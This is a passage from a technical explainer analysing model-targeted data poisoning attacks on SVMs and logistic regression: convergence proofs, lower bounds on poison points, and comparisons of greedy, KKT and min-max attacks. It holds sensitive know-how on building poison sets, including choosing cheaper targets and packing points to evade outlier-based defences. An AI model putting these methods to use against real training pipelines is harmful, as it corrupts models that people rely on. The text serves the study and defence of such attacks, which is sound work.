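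The constant is more useful when it can depend on the target. The published theorem achieves this by changing the condition: the target must be attainable at a strength of C_R(1 + δ), for some δ > 0. Training with a somewhat stronger regularizer than the victim's must therefore be able to produce it. Repeating the argument above at the higher strength shows that C_R · [R(θ_p) − R(θ)] is at most G(θ)/(1 + δ). Whenever the gap is positive, the excess is then at least δ/(1 + δ) times the gap, and this fraction takes the place of γ. (If the gap is zero or negative, the model is already ε-close.) In the averaging example the two constants agree:

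| Target | Largest possible δ | γ for this target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The published condition excludes only the edge of the attainable range, but the bound gets much weaker near that edge. Guaranteeing the same ε takes more than twelve times as many rounds at 0.79 as at 0.5, even before allowing for the larger Δ.

A target trained with the victim's own regularizer is certain to be attainable at strength C_R but may not be at a higher strength. An attacker who wants the guarantee can train the target with a stronger regularizer. Doubling the strength makes the constant at least ½, while a 10% increase guarantees only 1/11. The stronger regularizer also shrinks the target's weights, so the attacker has to check that the target still makes the desired mistakes.

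The proof fails at the edge, but the attack still works. With a target of 0.8, it keeps adding points at x = 1, and after k of them the model is 8/(10 + k) away from the target. After 90 points, the distance is 0.08 and the maximum gap is 0.019.

#### The constant for SVMs

For SVMs, an appendix by Suya and colleagues shows that γ is at least 1 − 2 · C_R · R(θ_p). At first sight this could be negative, since the quick check on an SVM target only showed that C_R · R(θ_p) is at most 1. A slightly longer check gives ½. Scale the target to sθ_p, and let h(s) be its average hinge loss on the data set that produces it. Because the target is optimal, the slope of h at s = 1 must cancel the slope of the penalty, which is 2 · C_R · R(θ_p). Since h is convex and h(0) = 1, it follows that

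2 · C_R · R(θ_p) ≤ 1 − h(1)

The appendix's bound is therefore at least h(1), the target's average hinge loss on its own training data, so it can reach zero only if that loss is zero. Poisoned training sets contain many contradictory examples, which tend to keep h(1) well above zero.

The appendix does not establish the bound for image data, although γ may well be positive, because it assumes that a point can take any feature values. It uses test points with a single nonzero feature of size 1/|w|, where w is one of the target's weights. If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, such a point is permitted only when |w| is at least 1. With C_R = 0.09, the inequality above limits the length of the weight vector to 3.3, so at most eleven of the 784 weights can be that large.

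### When the search misses the best point

For the approximate search used with logistic regression, Suya and colleagues' similar guarantee depends on always finding at least a fixed fraction of the maximum gap. Call that fraction a. The proof supports the guarantee only if a is large enough. With an inexact search, the excess in each round is at least

(a − 1/(1 + δ)) · G(θ_j)

so the argument needs a to be greater than 1/(1 + δ).

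The restriction matters in the averaging example, where C_R = 0.25 and a target of 0.5 give a threshold of one quarter. If the search always returns a point with exactly a tenth of the maximum gap, the first point is at x = 0.325 instead of x = 1. Later points rise but never pass 0.51, and the model settles at 0.406 with a maximum gap of 0.05. More poison doesn't help because the regularizer cancels the chosen points' pull toward the target. With a strongly convex loss and no regularizer, any positive fraction a is enough, and ε grows by a factor of 1/a.

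The guarantee weakens less if the search misses the maximum by at most a fixed amount η. The bound then grows by η/γ, so the attack still comes within about that distance of the target. In the logistic regression experiments, the attack steadily approached its targets, so the search was probably good enough there.

### Distance between the weights

The constant γ is unnecessary if the attacker is content with a slower rate. The following argument is a short repair and does not appear in either version of the paper. Suppose the regularized training objective is strongly convex with constant μ, which is C_R for an SVM with the usual penalty. Let D be a data set that produces the target. Strong convexity means that any other model's objective on D exceeds the target's by at least (μ/2)‖θ − θ_p‖². That difference is the average loss gap on D plus the difference in penalties, and replacing the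 average with the maximum can only increase it. Hence

G(θ) + C_R · [R(θ) − R(θ_p)] ≥ (μ/2)‖θ − θ_p‖²

for every θ. The left side is the excess loss from the proof, so in the best of T rounds

‖θ_j − θ_p‖ ≤ √(2(α(T) + Δ)/(μT))

which is of order √(log T / T). This covers every attainable target, including those at the edge. In the averaging example with a target of 0.8 and a model at distance d below it, the gap is 0.2d + 0.5d² and the difference in penalties is −0.2d + 0.125d². The terms in d cancel and leave 0.625d², exactly what the inequality gives for μ = 1.25. The excess shrinks much faster than the gap as d goes to zero, which is why no positive γ exists there.

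If the loss is Lipschitz, the maximum loss gap is at most a constant times the distance between the weights, so it also goes to zero at this slower rate. The original theorem is still better for targets well inside the attainable range.

The preprint's abstract claims that the distance to the target is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of poison points. The preprint's theorem instead gives a rate of log T / T for the loss gap, and Suya and colleagues dropped the claim from the abstract of the published paper. If the distance is between weights, the claim is close to what the repair proves, but the repair gives only an upper bound, with an extra factor of √(log T).

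For the hinge loss, Suya and colleagues link the two distances directly. If the absolute weights of each model add up to at most r, and the current model is ε-close to the target, then the absolute differences between their weights add up to at most r · ε. The proof needs only one test point, which has label +1 and features equal to 1/r where the target's weight is larger and −1/r elsewhere. (The printed proof has these signs reversed for the label it uses.) Both models have margins between −1 and 1 on this point, so neither hinge loss is on its flat part, and the loss gap is exactly the sum of the absolute weight differences divided by r.

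Conversely, if two SVMs have nearly equal weights and the features are bounded, their losses are nearly equal everywhere. So if an SVM is ε-close to its target, the target is also close to the SVM, within a constant multiple of ε, even though the measure is one-way.

Pixels can't be negative, so the test point above is not a permitted image. If r is at least 1, we can split the point into two images with opposite labels, one for the weights that are too low and one for those that are too high, and get the same result with 2r in place of r. On MNIST 1–7, r could in principle be as high as 93, and an ε of 0.1 would then allow a total difference of about 19 across the 784 weights. The weights of the SVM that the attack induced for the 10% target were much closer, at a Euclidean distance of 0.07 from the target's, which limits the total difference to about 2.

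## How many points the attack uses against the fewest possible

The convergence theorem's estimates are too loose to show whether the attack uses more points than necessary. Suya and colleagues therefore proved Theorem 2, which gives a lower bound on the number of poison points any attack needs to produce a given target model.

A related quantity in machine teaching, the teaching dimension, is the size of the smallest training set that teaches a learner a chosen model. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) derived it for SVMs, logistic regression and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). In machine teaching, the teacher builds the whole training set and may use any inputs, whereas a poisoner has to outweigh N clean examples using only permitted points, so it usually needs far more points.

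### Comparing the target with one other model

Training produces the target only if no other model has a lower objective on the clean and poison points together. On the clean data alone, some models do better than the target. Take any one of them, θ. The target trails it by

B(θ) = L(θ_p; D_c) − L(θ; D_c) + N · C_R · [R(θ_p) − R(θ)]

and each poison point can reduce this deficit by at most

E(θ) = G(θ) + C_R · [R(θ) − R(θ_p)]

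where G(θ) is the maximum loss gap. With fewer than B(θ)/E(θ) poison points, the deficit stays above zero wherever the attacker puts them. The model θ then still has a lower objective than the target, so training won't produce the target. Theorem 2 states that the number of poison points must be at least B(θ)/E(θ) for every θ, and the best bound is the highest of these ratios.

Both quantities appeared in the convergence proof. E(θ) is the excess loss, and B(θ) is Δ when θ is the clean model.

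Any θ gives a valid bound, so the attacker can compute bounds from the models that the attack already trains. The search for the next point has found G(θ_t), so only the clean loss and the penalties remain to be evaluated. The attack can keep the highest bound and return it with the poison points.

In the averaging example with a target of 0.5, B(θ) is 5(0.25 − θ²) and E(θ) is ½(0.5 − θ)(1.5 − θ). The bound simplifies to 10(0.5 + θ)/(1.5 − θ):

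| Poison points so far | Current model | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 0.444 | 8.9 |
| 9 | 0.474 | 9.5 |

The bound approaches 10 as the model approaches 0.5. After nine points it is 9.5, so the attack's ten points are the fewest possible.

### Bounds for the SVM experiments

Theorem 2 applies to attacks that produce a model exactly, whereas this attack stops once it is ε-close to its target. Suya and colleagues also derived a bound for ε-close models, but for SVMs it can be too weak to use. This bound subtracts N · C_R · R* from the numerator, where R* is an upper limit on the regularizer. The simplest limit for an SVM is R* = 1/C_R, which makes the subtracted term N, or 13,007 on MNIST 1–7. That is more than twice the clean loss of any of their targets, so the bound is negative.

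For the experiments they applied Theorem 2 to the induced model instead, because the attack does produce that model exactly. They ran the attack a second time with the induced model as its target and kept the highest bound from any round. The fewest points that could produce the induced model must lie between this bound and the number the attack used:

| Data set and target | Points used | Poisoning ratio | Lower bound | Bound ÷ points used |
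|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, cluster 0 | 1,866 | 12% | 1,667 | 89% |
| Adult, cluster 1 | 2,097 | 13% | 1,831 | 87% |
| Adult, cluster 2 | 2,163 | 14% | 1,863 | 86% |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 1,737 | 13% | 874 | 50% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 | 71% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 | 79% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 1.8% | 15 | 47% |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 4.9% | 45 | 51% |
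| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 9.4% | 83 | 49% |

The clean sets have 15,682 examples for Adult, 13,007 for MNIST 1–7 and 1,800 for Dogfish. The three Adult clusters are the low-income subpopulations under attack.

On Adult the attack is close to optimal, since no other attack could produce the same models with 15% fewer points. On Dogfish, and for the 5% target on MNIST 1–7, a better attack might need only about half as many. The Dogfish counts are small, though, so a better attack could save at most 17 points on the 10% target.

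An attack with a high ratio can still need many poison points. For the 15% target on MNIST 1–7, the attacker added almost one poison point for every two clean images, and the bound shows that any attack producing the same model must add more than one for every three.

Suya and colleagues also computed lower bounds for the models that the KKT attack induced on MNIST 1–7 with the same numbers of points as the greedy attack. The bounds were 856, 4,058 and 5,031 points, or 49%, 74% and 81% of the points used, so the two attacks were about equally far from their bounds.

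### Loose bounds and wasted points

A gap between the bound and the number of points used can mean that the attack wastes points or that the bound is too low. In the averaging example with a target of 0.45, the attack wastes points. After 13 points the model is at 0.391. The bound for that model is 6.4, and seven points can produce it (six at 1 and one at about 0.65). The attack used almost twice as many because two of its points were at −1 and cancelled some of the others.

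On MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, the bound peaked partway through the run and then fell. Because further rounds did not raise it, Suya and colleagues suggest that the bound may already be tight and that the attack probably uses more points than it needs on these data sets. This is weak evidence, because the run tests only the models that the attack happens to pass through.

A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that there are always models closer to the induced model that give a bound at least as high as the peak, even if the attack's own later models do not. Along a straight line from the model at the peak to the induced model, both B(θ) and E(θ) shrink to zero. Because the objective is convex, B(θ) shrinks no faster than in proportion to the remaining distance, while E(θ) shrinks at least that fast. The ratio B(θ)/E(θ), and with it the bound, therefore rises or stays the same as the model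 moves along the line.

Searching over all models for the highest lower bound would largely show how much of the gap is waste. If the loss is convex and continuous and the permitted range is closed and bounded, the minimax theorem implies that this bound equals the fewest points needed, provided the attacker can add fractional copies of points. With thousands of points, rounding to whole copies should make little difference, so almost all of any remaining gap would be waste. The search is feasible for an SVM, because checking whether B(θ) − n · E(θ) is positive for any θ, given a trial number n, is a concave maximization. Suya and colleagues searched only the models from the attack's run, so it is unknown how much of the gap on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish is waste.

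### Cheaper models with the same error

Theorem 2 gives the cost of one particular model, but an attacker who wants 15% error can settle for any model with that error. Suya and colleagues tested how much the choice matters using SVMs on MNIST 1–7. They made targets with both the original label-flipping method and their improved version, and counted the points needed to come within 0.1 of each target:

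| Target | Clean loss, original | Clean loss, improved | Points, original | Points, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error | 2,255 | 1,767 | 2,170 | 1,340 |
| 10% error | 4,941 | 3,233 | 5,810 | 2,432 |
| 15% error | 5,428 | 4,642 | 6,762 | 3,206 |

The attack used 3,206 points for the improved 15% target, far fewer than the 4,904 that Theorem 2 gives as the minimum for the model induced from the original 15% target. The two results are consistent because they concern different models with similar error rates. An attacker who cares only about error can therefore save more points by finding a target that needs fewer than by any improvement to the attack on the original target.

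The experiment also supports Suya and colleagues' prediction, drawn from the convergence theorem, that targets with lower clean loss are easier to reach. Ranking the six targets by clean loss gives the same order as ranking them by the number of points needed. But clean loss doesn't explain how much the number of points fell. At 15% error, the clean loss fell by 14% and the number of points by 53%. The improved 15% target has only 6% less clean loss than the original 10% target, yet it needed 45% fewer points. The two methods' targets may also differ in the size of their weights and in how much a single point can reduce their deficit, which may matter because the bound in Theorem 2 depends on both.

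For the original targets at the same threshold, the paper reports 2,170, 5,810 and 6,762 points in this experiment but 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192 in the main experiment. It does not explain the difference, which affects the exact savings. Even compared with the lower counts, the improved targets need 23%, 55% and 48% fewer points.

### A threshold for logistic regression

Suya and colleagues computed no lower bounds for logistic regression because E(θ) depends on the true maximum loss gap, which their approximate search may miss. Underestimating the gap would make the denominator too small, so the computed bound could exceed the true minimum number of poisoning points.

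Lu, Kamath and Yu, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoid this search. For logistic regression with two classes, no regularizer and no limits on the inputs, they prove that a poisoning ratio below

τ = max(⟨w, g⟩ / 0.278, 0)

cannot produce the target, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Here w is the target's weight vector and g is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at w. Computing τ requires no training.

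The threshold exists because a trained model's total gradient is zero, so the poison points have to cancel the clean gradient. In the direction of w, a poison point with margin m contributes −m/(1 + exp(m)), which reaches its minimum of about −0.278 at a margin of about 1.28. A point with a much larger margin contributes almost nothing, and a point with a negative margin contributes with the wrong sign. If the clean data pull the weights toward zero strongly enough, it takes many poison points to balance them.

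Theorem 2 gives the same threshold when θ is the target model with all its weights shrunk by a tiny fraction. The maximum loss gap then has a simple formula, so finding it requires no search.

When ⟨w, g⟩ isn't zero and inputs are unlimited, any poisoning ratio above the threshold τ is enough to produce the target. If inputs are limited, as pixels are, the attacker still needs a ratio of at least τ but may need more. On 200 artificial points in two dimensions, Lu, Kamath and Yu found that their gradient canceling attack produced the target once the ratio reached τ and failed below it.

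The threshold depends heavily on the size of the target's weights. In one example, the clean data are three points at −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1. The clean model gives every point a two-thirds chance of being +1. Doubling its weights raises that chance to four-fifths and changes no prediction, but producing the doubled model requires a poisoning ratio of at least 67%. An attacker can lower the threshold by shrinking the target's weights. For a logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, halving the weights lowered the estimated threshold from 1.15 to 0.54 and left the target's accuracy unchanged. With ten classes, the two-class formula gives only an estimate, and the proven minimum is about a quarter of that estimate. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* similarly distinguishes teaching exact weights from teaching only the decision boundary, which stays the same when the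 weights shrink in proportion.

Least-squares regression with unlimited inputs has no such threshold, because a single extreme point can have as much influence as the attacker wants. In the averaging example, adding one point at 5.5, if that were allowed, would move the mean of the ten zeros to 0.5.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a version of τ to predict which individual test images are hard to poison in a neural network. They change a clean network's weights by one gradient step, just large enough to put the image in a chosen wrong class, and compute τ for the changed weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared the wrong classes that were hardest and easiest for an attack to induce. The average τ was correctly higher for the harder wrong class in eight of the ten true classes, but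 lower for dogs and horses. τ is therefore useful here for ranking images by difficulty, but all the averages were below 0.4% and the attacks used 1% poison, so it doesn't rule out any of the attacks.

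## The comparison with the KKT attack

The threshold τ is based on the fact that a trained model's total gradient is zero. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang used the same fact to build an attack that fixes the target model, then solves for poison points that make the gradient zero there. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, standard equations that hold at the solution of an optimization problem. Suya and colleagues considered it the best existing attack for reaching a chosen model, so it was the main attack they compared with their own. They left out Mei and Zhu's older attack because it had no open-source implementation and Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had reported that it did worse than the KKT attack.

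### Solving for the poison points

With the penalty ½‖θ‖² and n poison points, training produces the target θ_p exactly when

∑ clean ∇l(θ_p; x, y) + ∑ poison ∇l(θ_p; x, y) + (N + n) · C_R · θ_p = 0

where ∇l is the gradient of the loss, its slope with respect to each weight. Once the attacker has chosen the target and n, the first and third terms are known, and only the poison points in the second term are left to find. The attacker can test a candidate set by adding up gradients, without training anything, so the inner half of the two-level problem disappears.

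For the hinge loss, a point with a margin below 1 under the target has the gradient −yx, and a point with a margin above 1 has a gradient of zero. If all the poison points have margins below 1, the condition becomes

∑ poison yx = b, where b = ∑ clean ∇l(θ_p; x, y) + (N + n) · C_R · θ_p

The left side only adds up features, so many different sets of poison points satisfy it. The attacker can replace all the poison points labelled +1 with copies of their average, and do the same for those labelled −1, without changing the sum. The averages also have margins below 1, because the margin of an average is the average of the margins. Two distinct points, each repeated many times, can therefore replace thousands of different ones. Suya and colleagues describe the general result behind the KKT attack. If n poison points produce a model in a two-class problem, then at most n points at only two locations,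 one per class, can produce exactly the same model.

The KKT attack looks for those two locations. With n₊ copies of a point x₊ and n₋ copies of a point x₋, it minimizes

‖n₊x₊ − n₋x₋ − b‖²

over permitted points. For a fixed split of the budget between the classes this is a convex problem, so a standard solver finds the best pair. The attacker then tries a grid of splits and keeps the best result. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) credits this grid search with making the attack much faster than its competitors in two-class problems.

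In the averaging example, with ten clean points at 0 and a target of 0.5, the condition gives x = 0.5 + 5/n. Ten copies of 1 satisfy it, and so do twenty copies of 0.75. For a target of 0.45, nine copies of 0.95 produce the target exactly, whereas the greedy attack overshoots at the ninth point and then swings back and forth. The KKT attack avoids this overshooting and swinging if a solution exists and the solver finds it.

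The example also shows why the KKT attacker must fix n in advance. The best location changes with n, so a solution for ten points cannot be reused as the first half of a solution for twenty, and each new budget needs a new run. The greedy attack produces its points in order, so its first 500 points are also its attack for a budget of 500.

The two-location result requires the average of permitted points to be permitted too. Image data meets this condition because the average of several images is still a valid image. The argument doesn't carry over directly to the Adult census dataset, where most features are binary, because averaging a married person's record with an unmarried person's doesn't give a valid record.

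### The design of the experiments

Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same target models and measured how close each attack came to them. They used linear SVMs and logistic regression on three data sets.

On Adult, the attacks targeted subpopulations. Suya and colleagues sorted the records into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar examples, and took the low-income people in each. For each learner, they kept the three groups that the clean model classified best, all with 100% accuracy. They call this way of picking groups rather arbitrary, since a real attacker would more likely choose people by demographic traits.

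The aim was to raise overall error to about 5%, 10% and 15% on the MNIST 1–7 digits and 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dogfish photographs. The Dogfish models take as input 2,048 features per photograph, extracted by a pretrained neural network, rather than pixels, so there are more features than the 1,800 training examples.

Suya and colleagues ran the greedy attack first, stopping when its model was ε-close to the target under the thresholds given earlier. The number of points it had used, n_p, was the maximum budget for the KKT attack. The KKT attack needs a separate run for each budget, so they tried it only at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of n_p.

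Every result is an average over four runs, and in most settings all four gave exactly the same number of mistakes. The repetition therefore rules out luck in the solvers, but it shows little about how the results would change with other data or other targets.

### Subpopulations in the census data

The table gives the test accuracy on the attacked subpopulation in percent, with the greedy attack first and the KKT attack second. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker, and every target model has 0% accuracy.

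| Learner and cluster | n_p | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, cluster 0 | 1,866 | 98.4 / 96.8 | 51.6 / 65.4 | 35.6 / 14.9 | 2.7 / 1.1 | 0.5 / 15.4 |
| SVM, cluster 1 | 2,097 | 77.1 / 72.2 | 23.6 / 41.0 | 0.7 / 2.8 | 0.7 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 6.9 |
| SVM, cluster 2 | 2,163 | 24.3 / 94.9 | 20.3 / 15.9 | 12.1 / 34.3 | 0.3 / 21.6 | 0.3 / 20.3 |
| Logistic, cluster 0 | 2,005 | 75.6 / 82.1 | 42.2 / 71.7 | 15.9 / 46.7 | 1.9 / 36.6 | 0.4 / 24.3 |
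| Logistic, cluster 1 | 1,630 | 94.9 / 98.1 | 79.0 / 97.2 | 34.1 / 96.7 | 6.1 / 95.8 | 0.5 / 95.8 |
| Logistic, cluster 2 | 2,428 | 94.5 / 97.9 | 45.8 / 93.9 | 5.8 / 89.8 | 0.6 / 79.2 | 0.6 / 60.2 |

At the full budget, the greedy attack outperforms the KKT attack in all six comparisons, and for logistic regression it does so at every budget. The gap is largest for Cluster 1, where the greedy attack made the logistic regression misclassify almost everyone in the group, while the KKT attack left 95.8% correctly classified.

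The SVM results are less one-sided. The KKT attack does better in five of the fifteen cells, sometimes by a lot, as on cluster 0 at 60% of the budget. It is also erratic. On that cluster it cut accuracy to 1.1% with about 1,490 points, but only to 15.4% with the full 1,866.

An attacker can try all five budgets and submit the best poison set, so they don't have to accept the worse result. That gives the KKT attack 1.1%, 1.4% and 15.9% on the three SVM clusters, against 0.5%, 0.0% and 0.3% for the greedy attack. Most of the greedy attack's advantage at the full budget disappears on the first two clusters, but it remains large on the third and throughout logistic regression.

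### Overall error with SVMs

For SVMs trained on digits and photographs the two attacks are close. The clean models have test accuracies of 98.9% on MNIST 1–7 and 98.5% on Dogfish. The cells again give the greedy attack first:

| Target | Target's accuracy | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 94.0 | 97.1 / 97.3 | 96.1 / 96.4 | 95.7 / 95.7 | 94.9 / 94.9 | 94.6 / 94.3 |
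| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 88.8 | 95.5 / 95.8 | 92.1 / 93.4 | 90.9 / 92.7 | 90.7 / 91.1 | 90.2 / 90.2 |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 83.3 | 97.8 / 98.3 | 98.1 / 96.3 | 97.3 / 97.2 | 92.7 / 98.3 | 85.9 / 82.7 |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 89.3 | 95.8 / 97.0 | 93.3 / 94.0 | 91.2 / 92.2 | 90.2 / 90.7 | 89.8 / 90.3 |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 78.3 | 95.7 / 95.5 | 92.2 / 92.5 | 88.7 / 90.3 | 84.7 / 84.7 | 82.0 / 82.3 |
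| Dogfish, 30% error | 67.2 | 95.7 / 95.5 | 90.7 / 93.5 | 82.5 / 88.3 | 75.2 / 78.3 | 71.7 / 71.8 |

The greedy attack is ahead in 20 of the 30 cells, the KKT attack is ahead in six, and they tie in four. Many of the differences are small. The Dogfish test set has 600 photographs, so the greedy attack's lead of 0.5 points on the 10% target at full budget amounts to three photographs. Its larger leads on Dogfish come at intermediate budgets for the 30% target.

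The results for the 15% target on MNIST 1–7 differed from the rest. With 80% of the budget, almost 5,000 points, the KKT attack barely hurt the classifier. With the full budget, it drove accuracy down to 82.7%, below the target's 83.3% and well below the greedy attack's 85.9%. The greedy attack also progressed unevenly. Its model was slightly more accurate at 40% of the budget than at 20%, and most of the damage came in the last 40% of the points.

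These intermediate figures understate what an attacker could do with the same number of points. At 60% of the budget for the 15% target, the greedy attack had added about 3,700 points and accuracy was still 97.3%. The same attack aimed at the 5% target lowered accuracy to 94.6% with 1,737 points. An attacker with a small budget would therefore do better with a less ambitious target, and the columns below 100% mainly show how each attack approaches a target suited to a larger budget.

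### Overall error with logistic regression

Here the KKT attack mostly fails. The clean accuracies are 99.1% on MNIST 1–7 and 98.5% on Dogfish:

| Target | n_p | Target's accuracy | KKT, 20% of n_p | KKT, all of n_p | Greedy, 20% of n_p | Greedy, all of n_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 756 | 94.7 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 2,113 | 89.0 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
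| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 3,907 | 84.5 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 87.1 |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 62 | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 120 | 79.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.2 | 80.7 |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 181 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.5 | 92.3 | 72.5 |

On Dogfish, the poisoned models are slightly more accurate than the clean one. On MNIST 1–7, the KKT attack does some damage with a fifth of the budget, but using the full budget adds almost none. If a shortage of points were the problem, the attack should improve as the budget grows, so the problem is more likely the solver.

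On their group's website, Suya and colleagues describe their greedy attack as clearly better than the KKT attack on subpopulations and comparable when the goal is overall error. The tables suggest that its advantage depends more on the type of classifier. With logistic regression, the greedy attack wins all 45 comparisons, for both goals. With SVMs the advantage is much smaller, and on Adult part of it disappears if the KKT attacker may keep their best run.

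### Distance to the target

The attacks aim to reproduce a particular model, and accuracy measures this only indirectly. Suya and colleagues therefore also plotted the maximum loss gap between the induced model and the target, and the Euclidean distance between their weights.

For the SVM on cluster 0 of Adult, the greedy attack steadily reduces both distances to the target model. At the full budget, each is less than 2% of the corresponding distance for the KKT attack. The greedy attack stopped when its maximum gap fell to 0.01, so the KKT model's maximum gap was probably above 0.5, meaning that its hinge loss on at least one permitted record exceeded the target's by more than 0.5.

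With an SVM, the KKT attack also failed to approach the 10% target reliably on MNIST 1–7. On Dogfish, it converged to the SVM's 10% target, but more slowly than the greedy attack. With logistic regression, it did not converge reliably on any of the three data sets.

On MNIST 1–7, both attacks ended at 90.2% accuracy for the 10% target, although the distance plots show only the greedy attack approaching the target model. The extra closeness gains nothing for an attacker who only wants errors, but it matters more to one who cares which errors the model makes. A subpopulation attack, for example, should not noticeably affect the rest of the population, but the accuracies on Adult cover only the targeted subpopulation, so they don't show whether it does.

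### Why the KKT attack falls short

Suya and colleagues attribute the poor convergence to the KKT attack's requirement that the target be reproduced exactly. The two-location result guarantees an exact solution only for a budget as large as some poison set known to produce the target. The targets came from adding relabelled copies of training points, which took 6,510, 8,648 and 10,825 copies for the three SVM targets on MNIST 1–7. The KKT attack was limited to 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192 points, and an exact solution may not exist at those sizes. The greedy attack only needs each point to bring the model closer to the target, so it can get near the target with fewer points than an exact copy requires.

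When no exact solution exists, the KKT attack settles for the smallest leftover gradient at the target. That is not the same as the closest model. If g is the leftover gradient of the victim's averaged objective, strong convexity gives

‖θ_atk − θ_p‖ ≤ ‖g‖ / C_R

With C_R = 0.09, the distance from the target model can be as much as eleven times the leftover gradient. Two poison sets with equally small leftover gradients can produce models at very different distances from the target, depending on how sharply the objective curves in the direction of the error. This would help explain why extra points sometimes made the KKT attack worse.

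However, having too few poisoning points can't be the whole explanation. On MNIST 1–7, the KKT attack got within 0.3 percentage points of the 5% target's accuracy, even though that target had the tightest budget relative to its known solution, about 27%.

For logistic regression, Suya and colleagues blame the shape of the problem. A poison point's gradient under the logistic loss is

−yx / (1 + exp(y⟨θ_p, x⟩))

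so x appears both as a factor and inside the exponential. The squared leftover is no longer convex in x, and the solver can stop at a poor solution. There are also wide regions where it has little to go on, because a point that the target classifies with a large margin has almost no gradient. A solver stuck there would return harmless points, which would fit the Dogfish results, though this is a conjecture.

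The greedy attack's search is not concave for logistic regression either, but Suya and colleagues found it much easier to solve in practice. A badly chosen point also does less harm in the greedy attack, because it is one among hundreds or thousands, and the next search starts from a retrained model and can compensate for it. The KKT attack copies its two points until the budget is used up, so a mistake in either one is repeated in every copy of that point.

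### How far the comparison is fair

The greedy attack's success determined the full budget, n_p, and its stopping rule guaranteed a small maximum loss gap at that budget, so the small gap there is unsurprising. The difference in convergence doesn't come from the stopping rule alone, because the plots also cover smaller budgets and Euclidean distance is a more neutral measure. But the KKT attack could have looked better in a test that used budgets at which it succeeds. On cluster 0 of Adult, the KKT attack would have won with a budget of about 1,490 points.

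Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed the KKT attack to get past defences that discard suspicious training points. Packing the poison into two locations helps it evade detectors that look for isolated points, because each poisoned point is surrounded by copies of itself. The victims here had no defence, so these experiments did not measure this advantage.

Good two-location attacks may exist even where the KKT attack fails, because the two-location result applies to any poison set, including the greedy attack's own. For logistic regression on Dogfish with the 30% target, the greedy attack used 181 points to bring accuracy down to 72.5%. If the range of permitted features contains every average of these points, some set of at most 181 points at two locations produces the same model. The KKT attack, aimed at a slightly different model, ended at 99.5%. Rerunning the KKT attack with the greedy attack's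 induced model as its target would be a cleaner test, because a solution would be sure to exist and any failure would be due to the solver. Lu, Kamath and Yu's gradient canceling, a later refinement of the KKT attack, reached logistic regression targets on small artificial data.

Suya and colleagues also ran an end-to-end comparison on MNIST 1–7, in which the greedy attack reached the desired error rates much faster. But the greedy attack used targets from the improved method, while the KKT attack used targets from the original one. The improved targets alone save the greedy attack many poisoning points, so this experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the attack rather than the targets.

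In a later benchmark, Suya, Zhang and colleagues fixed the poisoning ratios in advance, between 0.1% and 3%, so that neither attack chose the budget. They ran the greedy attack, the KKT attack and two others on MNIST 1–7, Dogfish and the Enron emails. On each data set, the attacks performed mostly alike. These budgets are much smaller than most of those in the original comparison. For example, 3% of MNIST 1–7 is 390 points, while the SVM target with 10% error took 5,458. On Enron, several of the attacks did worse at higher ratios. Suya, Zhang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the best possible attack never gets weaker as its budget grows, so they read the drops as a sign that these attacks are not optimal, although better tuning might remove some of the drops.

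## Comparisons with the min-max attack and other attacks

The greedy attack and the KKT attack both start from a target model, but the min-max attack originally did not. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang designed it in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) to find out how much damage any attacker could do to a given data set. The attack therefore comes with a certificate, an approximate upper limit on the victim's loss whatever points the attacker adds.

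### A game over the training loss

The two-level problem is hard partly because the attacker and the victim care about different quantities. The attacker wants a high loss on new data, while the victim minimizes the loss on the training set. Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the attacker's goal with one that matches the victim's. If the training set is large and the model suitably regularized, the average loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training data. Losses are never negative, so the clean data's loss can't exceed the total loss on clean and poison points together. The attacker can therefore try to raise the same total that the victim tries to lower. The highest value they can force, averaged over the N clean examples, is

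M = max over D_p of min over θ of (1/N) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

Here the attacker moves first and the victim responds. Letting the attacker move second can only help them, and it makes their problem much easier, because once they know θ they can put every poison point wherever the loss is highest. Write ρ for the poisoning ratio. Then for any model θ,

M ≤ U(θ) = (1/N) · L(θ; D_c) + ρ · max l(θ; x, y)

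For a convex loss, U is convex too, so gradient descent can find its lowest value. The min-max attack does this over ρN rounds:

1. Find the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model θ_t, and add it to the poison set.
2. Compute U(θ_t) from that point's loss, and keep the lowest value so far as the certificate.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers (1/N) · L(θ; D_c) + ρ · l(θ; x, y) for that point.

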